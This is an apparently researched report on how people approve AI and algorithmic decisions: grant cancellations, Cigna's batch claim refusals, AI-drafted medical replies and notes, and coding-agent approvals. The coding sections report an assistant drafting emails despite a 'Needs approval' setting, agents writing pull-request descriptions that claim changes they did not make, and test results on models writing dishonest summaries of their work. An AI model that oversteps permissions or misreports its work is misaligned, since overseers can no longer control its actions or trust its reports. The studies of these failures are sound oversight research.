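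McDonald, whose name was on the letters, was in almost the reverse position. He testified that he was "the final decider", but McMahon did not accept this because his own email contradicted it. He also could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. She called his signature "a fig leaf". Under the philosophical account of oversight described earlier, he lacked causal power, since his objections changed nothing, and he had limited epistemic access, since he did not know where the reasons came from. He had agreed to the use of his name, but that could not make the choice of grants his own.

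McMahon declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds. Her order does not require the government to pay the money immediately. The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. According to the summary, the question on appeal is whether the cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

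### What reading the applications would have changed

DOGE made two separate mistakes by using an unlawful criterion and applying it without reading the files. McMahon's ruling rests on the criterion and on DOGE's lack of authority. When the government argued that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether the DEI label fitted, she answered that it "did not matter" whether the label was correct, because the injury came from cancelling grants for that reason at all.

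The grantees also argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. McMahon did not decide this claim because the grantees had already won on other grounds, and because two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about grants. The ruling therefore does not establish a duty to read the file. Older cases on officials who rely on staff summaries address that question more directly.

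Reading the applications would have corrected the label on the whaling museum, the plastics history and other projects with no real link to DEI, but it would probably not have saved many of them. DOGE had about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared about 40. It marked 1,057 as DEI and cancelled the other 420 or so because they dated from the Biden administration. Cavanaugh testified that no DEI grant could be on the list to keep, so all of the roughly 40 spared grants came from the unmarked group. About nine in ten grants without a DEI mark were therefore cancelled anyway. If an official had read the museum's application and removed the false reason, its grant would most likely still have been cancelled.

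When a project did concern race, religion or sex, its application would have confirmed the label. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the project aimed to recognise their contributions. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, because the programme "focuses on veterans". Both answers are fairly accurate given Fox's question, and the applications would have supported them. A diligent reader applying the same test would have reached the same unlawful result with better evidence. The same is true of the Colfax film, whose subject Fox understood well.

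For the roughly 420 grants without a DEI mark, only the award date counted, so the application was irrelevant.

Applying a lawful criterion would have required reading the grant files. The government told the court that it wanted to reward merit and cut waste, but a few lines in a spreadsheet are not enough to judge either, and DOGE made no attempt to compare the grants on merit. Federal rules also allow an agency to end a grant if the recipient breaks its terms, as the letters alleged, but to establish that, someone at the NEH would have had to read the terms and the recipient's reports. McMahon's order still allows the agency to cancel individual grants on lawful grounds such as these.

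## Health insurance refusals signed without opening the file

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported those figures with The Capitol Forum in March 2023, after reviewing internal Cigna documents.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared the codes on a bill with a fixed list and did not use a language model. Cigna had adopted it more than a decade earlier, and the figures are nearly five years old, so they don't show how well today's AI performs. They are still the clearest measurement of people approving a list instead of individual cases, because Cigna counted the refusals each doctor signed, whereas caseworkers in the asylum pilot reported their own times.

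### From bill to refusal

A doctor who bills an insurer puts a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis on the claim. PxDx then worked in four steps:

1. The software checked whether Cigna's list accepted that diagnosis as a reason for that procedure.
2. If the codes matched, Cigna paid automatically.
3. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for refusal and put it in a batch for a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
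4. The medical director signed the batch electronically, and the patient received a letter, signed by that doctor, refusing payment because the treatment was not medically necessary.

A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 claims took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

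Cigna designed PxDx this way to save money. Normally a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without checking them. PxDx made it cheap to refuse them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to PxDx. It had been paying every claim for the test, and it expected to refuse more than 17,800 a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

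Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that a doctor reviewed each mismatched claim individually and received no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna said the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". That list does not include the patient's medical record, so even by Cigna's account, the doctors approved refusals after reviewing little more than the procedure, the diagnosis code and the policy the claim had failed to meet.

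Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test in a letter signed by Cheryl Dopke, a medical director who refused about 60,000 claims in one month. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which nobody could have documented without a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Dopke's approval of the refusal was uninformed if she saw only the codes. The second doctor cited the records and still made a poor decision, so opening the file would not have been enough to ensure a good one.

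### What 1.2 seconds can prove

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals took 100 hours of doctors' time. The doctors may have reviewed some files carefully, but in 100 hours they could have spent two minutes each on at most 3,000 files, or 1 per cent, even if they signed the rest instantly. At least 99 per cent of the refusals therefore got less than two minutes.

Spending five minutes on every file would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors over the two months, so Muney is right that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna's scorecards show that Dopke refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, and that two colleagues refused more than 80,000 and 63,000.

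A very short time can show that a doctor did not review the file, but a long time doesn't prove a review, because the doctor may have left the screen open while doing something else. Cigna told the court that the evidence would show the 1.2-second figure to be inaccurate. It also argued that its doctors could work quickly because they relied on coverage policies based on published research. This is reasonable, since Cigna had settled in advance which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test, and comparing two codes doesn't require a medical file. But if so, the medical judgement was made when Cigna wrote the list of diagnoses, and the doctor's signature added nothing to an individual refusal.

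### Small sums, even rules and appeals

Cigna defends PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It used the system for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. The software paid 94 per cent of these claims automatically, and its refusals made up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the other 6 per cent were 300,000 refusals, the software handled about 5 million claims in the two months.

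Cigna (2023) said in a press release that the review came after treatment and so kept no patient from getting care. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim, and a doctor who had used the wrong code could resubmit the claim with the right one. A fixed list also treats identical claims the same way, which human reviewers do not always do. Muney adds that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care, because costs fall.

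PxDx does treat claims evenly, but only by their codes. As with the bakery's identical payment summaries, two patients with the same codes get the same answer even if their medical histories differ. The sums are also small, and few patients will fight over a few hundred dollars. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, described the insurer's reasoning to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

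Appeals are therefore the main protection against a wrong refusal, and several published figures show how well they work. Some concern Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people. These figures cover prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether to cover it. ProPublica reported in 2023 on a congressional committee's letter that gave the rates for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, gives the rates for all Medicare Advantage plans. Rogin, reporting for PBS News, cited federal data on a wider group of refusals.

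| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PxDx, Cigna's internal estimate | 5% | No figure |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage prior authorisations | About 20% | About 80% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorisations, 2023 | About 12% | More than 80% |
| 49 million refusals in federal data, 2021 | About 0.2% | No figure |

If 5 per cent of 300,000 patients appealed and 80 per cent of them won, Cigna would reverse 12,000 refusals. If only one in ten of the other 285,000 refusals was wrong, 28,500 wrong refusals would stand. The 80 per cent figure comes from a different kind of claim, and it cannot be applied to people who did not appeal, because those who do probably have stronger cases. Appeal figures also leave out claims that doctors corrected and resubmitted, which may be the most common remedy for a PxDx refusal.

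Some appeals also succeed because the patient's doctor sends decisive information that was missing when the first doctor signed the refusal. Cigna told the court that its medical directors "can and would overturn" a refusal if an appeal established that the test was necessary.

### Whether a signature counts as a review

Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 alleged that their insurance plans promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had met this condition because, by the patients' own account, doctors had used the software to refuse the claims.

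Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plans in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" was contrary to the plans' plain language, even assuming the plans gave Cigna discretion to interpret them. He also accepted that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot oversee the software.

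At this stage the judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so he decided only that such a signature would break the promise, not that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He dismissed the claim for the cost of the tests because the patients had not identified plan terms that covered them. Three of the six patients lost their PxDx claims because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the software had never handled their bills. The surviving claims concern the review itself, and patients could win them without proving that Cigna should have paid.

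In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A fixed rule for sorting claims is an algorithm in ordinary usage, but it would be hard to escape the ruling by calling the rule something else, because the question was whether a doctor had made the decision.

The case has not reached trial. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the patients asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request.

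UnitedHealth and Humana face lawsuits over a different kind of software, nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes the lead case, that of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured his leg and ankle and whose cover for rehabilitation ended after about 19 days. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of such refusals were overturned on appeal, but that only 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The often-quoted "90 per cent error rate" comes from those appeals, so it does not measure the tool's errors across all patients.

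According to the newsletter, internal documents show that staff had a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length and risked discipline if they missed it. A reviewer in that position could read the whole file and still have little freedom to act on it. In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota let the families' contract claims against UnitedHealth proceed, in part because the company's plan documents described decisions by clinical staff and physicians.

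### Laws that require a clinician to read the record

California already barred anyone except a competent licensed clinician from refusing care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' sign-off satisfied that rule too, and Drozd rejected the argument for the same reasons. That rule did not specify what the clinician had to read. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires the clinician to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, "the enrollee's medical or other clinical history" and the patient's individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by calling its system simple software. However, the clinician has to consider the history only "as applicable", and an insurer could argue that a routine vitamin D test doesn't call for it.

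Other states followed with different wording:

- Texas has barred automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly" since September 2025, and its insurance commissioner may inspect how reviewers use them.
- Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, requires insurers to tell the regulator whether software played a part in their refusals.
- Arizona's law took effect in mid-2026. A medical director must "individually review" each refusal on grounds of medical necessity and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. It is the most direct answer to batch signing, and it applies whether the recommendation comes from software or a nurse.

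State insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes. In April 2025, the federal agency that runs Medicare left proposed AI safeguards out of its final rule for 2026. It also planned a pilot, due to start in six states in January 2026, in which contractors use AI to screen some requests under traditional Medicare, but only a clinician can refuse them. The contractors earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse requests.

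From 2026, another federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans and some other insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation, and to publish their refusal rates and the share of requests they approve after appeal. It does not cover refusals to pay for treatment already given, the kind PxDx was used for.

None of these figures shows whether a clinician read the record. To check this, a regulator could ask an insurer for the number of refusals each doctor signed, the hours the doctor spent on them, and a log of which medical files the doctor opened. The first two would have exposed PxDx without a leak. A doctor can open a file without reading it, so the regulator could also take a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed and have independent doctors decide them again from the full record. That would measure the errors that appeal statistics miss. An insurer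 could also test its doctors, as in Anthropic's test with the planted command, by slipping in claims whose codes do not match but whose files plainly justify payment.

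## Doctors who sign AI-written replies and notes

Doctors who use AI to answer patients or write up visits see far more than Cigna's medical directors, who signed refusals in batches without the patient's file. These doctors see the whole text that the patient will read or that will go into the medical record. But they may not look at the source material, which is the patient's message and chart for a reply and the conversation for a visit note.

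### Drafted replies to patients

Many clinics let patients write to their doctor through a website or app, the patient portal. With AI drafting, a reply takes four steps:

1. The patient's message arrives in the doctor's inbox in the clinic's record system.
2. The system passes the message to a language model, sometimes with part of the chart, such as the latest assessment.
3. The doctor sees the message and a draft reply.
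4. The doctor edits the draft, discards it or sends it, and the system stores what she sent.

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the AI's draft reply tells her to take it with food. That is sensible advice for most people, but her chart lists a blood thinner, which makes ibuprofen risky. The model did not receive her list of medicines. The doctor can open the chart, but the draft gives no reason to.

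How much time doctors have for such checks depends on how much time they expect the drafts to save. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer to a patient and 28 seconds to edit an AI-written one. A doctor can read a short reply in 28 seconds, but can hardly read the chart as well. Savings in real clinics are less consistent. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports savings of about 20 seconds per message, which the effort of reviewing drafts may cancel out. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending, though many felt the drafts reduced their workload.

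### The planted-error study

Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch mistakes in such drafts, in a simulation they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they recruited 20 practising primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area and asked them to review and edit 18 AI-written replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

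- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill if untreated.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. Only five noticed the problem in the ketoacidosis reply, and only one corrected all four drafts. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others must have edited it and still left the error in. A hospital therefore can't take an edited draft as proof that the doctor checked the medical content.

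All but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. In a survey afterwards, 95 per cent of them called the drafts helpful, 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance, 80 per cent said it reduced their mental workload, and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use.

The sample was small, and the doctors may have taken less care than usual because the patients were fictitious. They all worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own reply. But Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If so, their vigilance would drop further in a clinic, where errors are probably rarer than the four in 18 here.

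The cases the doctors were answering included the warning signs of the clot and the ketoacidosis. Most of the doctors therefore had the information they needed, and their approvals were careless rather than uninformed. The error in the ibuprofen reply would be harder to catch, because the doctor has to open the chart to find the deciding fact.

### From a recorded visit to a signed note

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. Slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2025) describe one used in several health systems in 2024. The doctor picked the patient from the day's schedule and got spoken consent to record. The software produced a standard medical note almost at once. The doctor read and edited it in an online portal, where she could also open the transcript and play the audio, and then moved the text into the patient's record. The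 system later erased the recording and transcript.

| | Drafted reply | Visit note |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Sending the message | Filing the note in the record |
| Source material | Patient's message and chart | The conversation |
| On screen | Message and draft; the doctor has to open the chart | Draft note; the doctor can open the transcript and audio |
| Kept afterwards | The message as sent | The signed note, but in the 2024 systems no recording or transcript |

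The doctor has an advantage over most approvers because she took part in the conversation. Like the British caseworker who conducted the asylum interview herself, she can notice when something is missing from the note. But her memory is less reliable by the evening, after 20 other patients.

### Errors in the drafts

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18 per cent of these, invented content in 11.5 per cent, and real remarks that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3 per cent. In 19 drafts, or 5.3 per cent, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly recorded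 that the patient had diabetes, and another left out weight loss and fatigue that the patient had discussed. If the 356 drafts were typical, the pilot produced about 400 drafts with an error that serious.

The doctors were checking against their own memory, so they could not count anything they had forgotten. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared notes with transcripts instead. They ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model proposed thousands of possible errors. That model and one from another company then reviewed them, with instructions to reject any they reasonably could. After this review, 31 per cent of the notes still had at least one error. A doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample.

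Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, but the note had a physical examination section describing the rash. A doctor reading the note later would think a colleague had seen the rash.

The reported error rate depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9 to 79 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained an error. The rate also depends on whether it counts notes or sentences. Fox and colleagues cite a study with ties to a vendor in which 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47 per cent of AI-written sentences. At that rate, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes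 would contain at least one invention, if the errors fell at random.

Doctors also make mistakes in notes they write themselves, so it is fair to compare AI notes with those rather than with perfect notes. In another vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found invented content in 31 per cent of the AI notes and 20 per cent of the doctors' own notes for the same visits. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes also scored below human note-takers across five standardised cases in a test for the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces.

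### What is left after the doctor signs

These rates describe drafts, and a careful doctor could remove every error before signing. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors remain in signed visit notes. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) call for studies that track errors after signing, because other doctors copy notes into later ones, staff use them for billing, and other AI tools summarise them. They add that review will not catch everything, since a note does not show what it omits. AI reviewers also seem to have trouble noticing omissions, a problem that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls "omission blindness".

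The closest evidence concerns a different kind of document, the account of a hospital stay in a patient's discharge summary. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared the account written by the patient's doctors with an AI-written one for each of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors who did not know which was which read the patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each version.

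Two senior doctors then compared each pair of edited versions. They rated the AI-drafted versions clearly more complete. However, the human-drafted version had fewer false statements in 52 of the 200 comparisons, the AI-drafted version had fewer in 19, and the other 129 were even. Most of the differences were slight, and reviewers attributed many of them to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The models dated from 2023 and worked from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events, so newer models may do better. The editors had the record and worked under time limits like those on a ward, and some errors still got through. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports Small's warning that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct.

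Editing rates are easier to collect than error rates. In the scribe vendor's figures for 960 notes at UC Davis, doctors changed a median of 9 per cent of the words, and individual doctors' averages ranged from under 2 per cent to 69 per cent. They left 143 notes, or 15 per cent, entirely as drafted. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 41 per cent said they corrected nearly all the notes and 16 per cent a tenth or fewer.

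An unedited note may have needed no changes. A low average amount of editing is more worrying when a particular doctor never finds anything to correct, but Taylor and colleagues did not link each doctor's editing to the errors in the drafts. They also reported editing only for the pilot as a whole, so we can't tell whether doctors edited less as they got used to the tool. Programmers in Anthropic's test refused the planted command less often as a session went on, and doctors may tire in the same way over months. UC Davis plans to monitor this in the long term.

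### What doctors gain

AI scribes save some time, though less than their popularity might suggest. HealthDay's *AI based ambient scribes may reduce physician documentation time, burnout* describes a randomised trial with 238 doctors. Compared with the control group, doctors using Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes, and those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7 per cent less, a difference that could be due to chance.

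The effect on wellbeing may be larger. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 263 clinicians filled in a survey before and after using a scribe for 30 days. About half reported burnout at the start, and many fewer did afterwards. But the study had no comparison group, and about 40 per cent of those who enrolled did not complete both surveys. According to the Duke slides, the scribe's maker also helped to adapt the survey and recruit the hospitals.

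A tired doctor writing notes from memory in the evening also leaves things out, so an AI scribe that lets her write less and look at the patient more may improve care even if its drafts are flawed. That depends on her reading each draft properly, which takes up some of the time she saves.

### Linking each sentence to the recording

Some AI scribes let the doctor check a note without searching the whole transcript. *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, a help page from the vendor Abridge, describes how a doctor can highlight any text in the note to see the matching passage in the transcript, and double-click to hear the audio. The Home Office left such references out of its asylum summaries.

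There is little evidence yet on whether links lead to fewer errors. NYU Langone and its software supplier added citations to the hospital summaries only after the study, so the study did not test them. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) tested a similar design that put text beside the charts it was based on. Three doctors reviewed 24 reports and said the pairing helped them check each section. They rated the ease of finding information at 5.08, which is hardly better than usual if 5 out of 10 meant their normal practice, as it did in the quality ratings. They reported no clear time savings, because they were responsible for each report and had to verify all of it anyway. The pilot did not count missed errors.

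Links from the note to the transcript should work best against invented content. A doctor who highlights the description of the rash would find no examination in the transcript, only a remark that one was impossible. Links do little to reveal omissions, because the doctor cannot highlight a sentence that is not there. Software could also mark the parts of the conversation that the note does not use. Much of that would be small talk, but a doctor would be more likely to notice a patient's mention of weight loss there than its absence from a finished note. Neither method works once the hospital has erased the recording and the transcript.

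### What Veterans Affairs can trace

An institution may need to know months later which notes an AI helped to write. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could not find out, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026). The department was piloting an AI scribe, which it classed as high-impact, a status that required testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. It had also given staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, without classing them as high-impact. Staff were using these for much the same work. Of 135 prompts they had shared with one another, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising.

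The department did not label records written with the chat tools and could not identify them afterwards. The inspectors searched its system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because staff who report a wrong dose may file it under what happened to the patient, without knowing or mentioning that a chatbot drafted the note. If a model often left out allergies, the department would have no way to find the affected notes and correct them.

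VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, such as an entry in a patient's record. The inspectors had used Copilot to review interview transcripts and documents, then checked its output against the originals.

The inspectors recommended that the department define which clinical uses are allowed, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and add AI to its safety monitoring. The department agreed to all three, one of them only in principle, with a target date of April 2027. Its patient safety centre plans to add an AI category for error reports.

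## Coding agents: the description, the plan and the change itself

Programmers can check an AI's work more easily than the doctors and caseworkers described so far, because the code and the agent's change to it are text on the same computer, and a programmer can run the result to see whether it works. But a coding agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and what it asks the programmer to approve varies a lot.

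### Five things to approve

In an invented case, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to stop the shop from charging customers twice when they press Pay twice. She may have to approve any of the following before customers get the fix.

| Approval object | In the shop | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command | "python cleanup.py" | The exact text the computer will run | What the script does |
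| A plan | "Block repeat payments, then clean up duplicates" | The approach, before any work | The code, and whether the agent will keep to the plan |
| A set of edits | 40 changed lines in three files | The exact new text | Effects on code that did not change |
| A finished change with a description | "Fixes double charging. Adds tests.", above all the changed lines | Everything the agent changed, if she reads past the description | Whatever the description leaves out, if she does not |
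| A standing rule | "Always allow Python" | A type of command | Every command that will run under it |

The exact command on the screen may not show her what it will do, even though the command seems the easiest part to judge. "python cleanup.py" is the same text whether the script deletes temporary files or last month's orders, and the agent may have written the script a minute earlier. As with the bakery's payments, she can't tell the two apart without opening the file.

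A plan describes an action that does not exist yet. If a reviewer approves "clean up duplicates" thinking of duplicate charges, and the agent deletes duplicate customer accounts, she agreed to the plan's wording but not to the deletion. The edits show exactly what code changes, but one of them may alter a function also used by the refund page, which she cannot see while reviewing the edits.

A pull request is a request for the project's owners to add the agent's finished work to the shared code. It includes a title, a description and every changed line. It gives the reviewer the fullest source access of the five, provided she has time to read the code.

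### How often programmers say yes

By default, Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of these permission prompts. They reject 39 per cent of plans.

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click without looking. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the planted command, which is better evidence that people click by habit.

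Users may well read plans more closely than commands, but they also have other reasons to reject them. A developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, and doing so wastes little work because the agent has not yet made the change.

In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counted 5 per cent who allowed any command, and another 43 per cent whose rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. These users gave a single approval, perhaps months earlier, for commands that had not yet been written.

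Anthropic says that business customers who use the automated check instead of most approval prompts complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, though the customers keenest to use it may have been more productive anyway. Nuro, one of those customers, runs agents overnight that return finished pull requests by morning. The human then gives approval at the end, when there is much more to read and they can read a description instead of the change itself.

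### Who decides when to ask

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial products they tried in May and June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Cowork, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and two modes of ChatGPT. Most of the products either asked the user to approve one action after another or left the decision to an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control.

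The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected for email drafts, Claude still created a draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, and they had asked for one, but "Needs approval" did not mean what a user would expect, and users could stop the behaviour only by disabling the tool. Codex was more open about its AI reviewer, which was off by default but covered every tool in the session once the user switched it on.

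Researchers' proposals do more to reduce the user's effort. Six of the 21 let her write permissions in ordinary language, and in four of those an AI translates her sentence into the rules that the software enforces. This reverses the usual problem with summaries, because she approves her own words and an AI's interpretation of them governs the agent. Five other systems predict the rules from the context without asking her to specify any.

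Only six of the 21 clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial products mostly did better, but once a user let Cowork delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission, even when she reopened it later.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

How often does a pull request's description misstate the change? Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in fairly popular public projects. Reviewers had already accepted or closed all of them. Gong and colleagues gave each a score from 0 to 1:

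score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. File types measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests. Task type measures whether the wording fits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. Two team members labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the team used those labels to set the cut-off for a high mismatch at any score below 0.61.

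Suppose the shop's agent writes "Fixes double charging. Adds tests." but touches no test file. The pull request gets full marks for scope and task type and none for file types, so it scores 0.6, just below the threshold. If the agent instead writes one accurate sentence about a 2,000-line change, scope may score 0, but the total is still 0.7 and the pull request passes. A pull request that changes the right files but doesn't fix the double charging also passes, because the score doesn't depend on what the code does.

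By this measure, 406 pull requests, or 1.7 per cent, had a high mismatch. The score missed nearly half of the mismatches in the hand-labelled sample, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms, so the true share is probably higher. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for the agent Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot.

The team then sorted 432 pull requests it had judged wholly or partly mismatched. Of their descriptions, 45 per cent claimed changes the agent had not made, 22 per cent left out significant changes, and 19 per cent had only placeholder or boilerplate text. As in the doctors' notes, omissions are harder to catch than false claims.

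Reviewers accepted 28 per cent of the high-mismatch pull requests and 80 per cent of the others. The accepted high-mismatch pull requests took 56 hours on average, against 16 for the other accepted ones. Much of the gap in acceptance comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 high-mismatch pull requests and had only 8 of them accepted, so the gap may not mean that reviewers were spotting false descriptions. Without Copilot, reviewers accepted about 62 per cent of high-mismatch pull requests and 82 per cent of the others.

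Many of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished. Three-quarters of its mismatches were claims of changes it had not made, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request is not empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer could close an empty pull request without comparing its description with the code. The link between mismatch and rejection held after the team controlled for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change, but an observational study can't show that the description caused the rejection. Reviewers also accepted 115 high-mismatch pull requests, and the study does not record whether they had read the code.

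### Models' accounts of their own work

The agents in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models seem to describe their work more honestly. According to the website Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 (the developer's published report on its tests of the model) shows that it wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6 per cent of cases in one test, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. Honesty tests usually give the model some reason to be dishonest, so neither figure is likely to be the rate in ordinary work.

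Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false if it judges the harm to be low.

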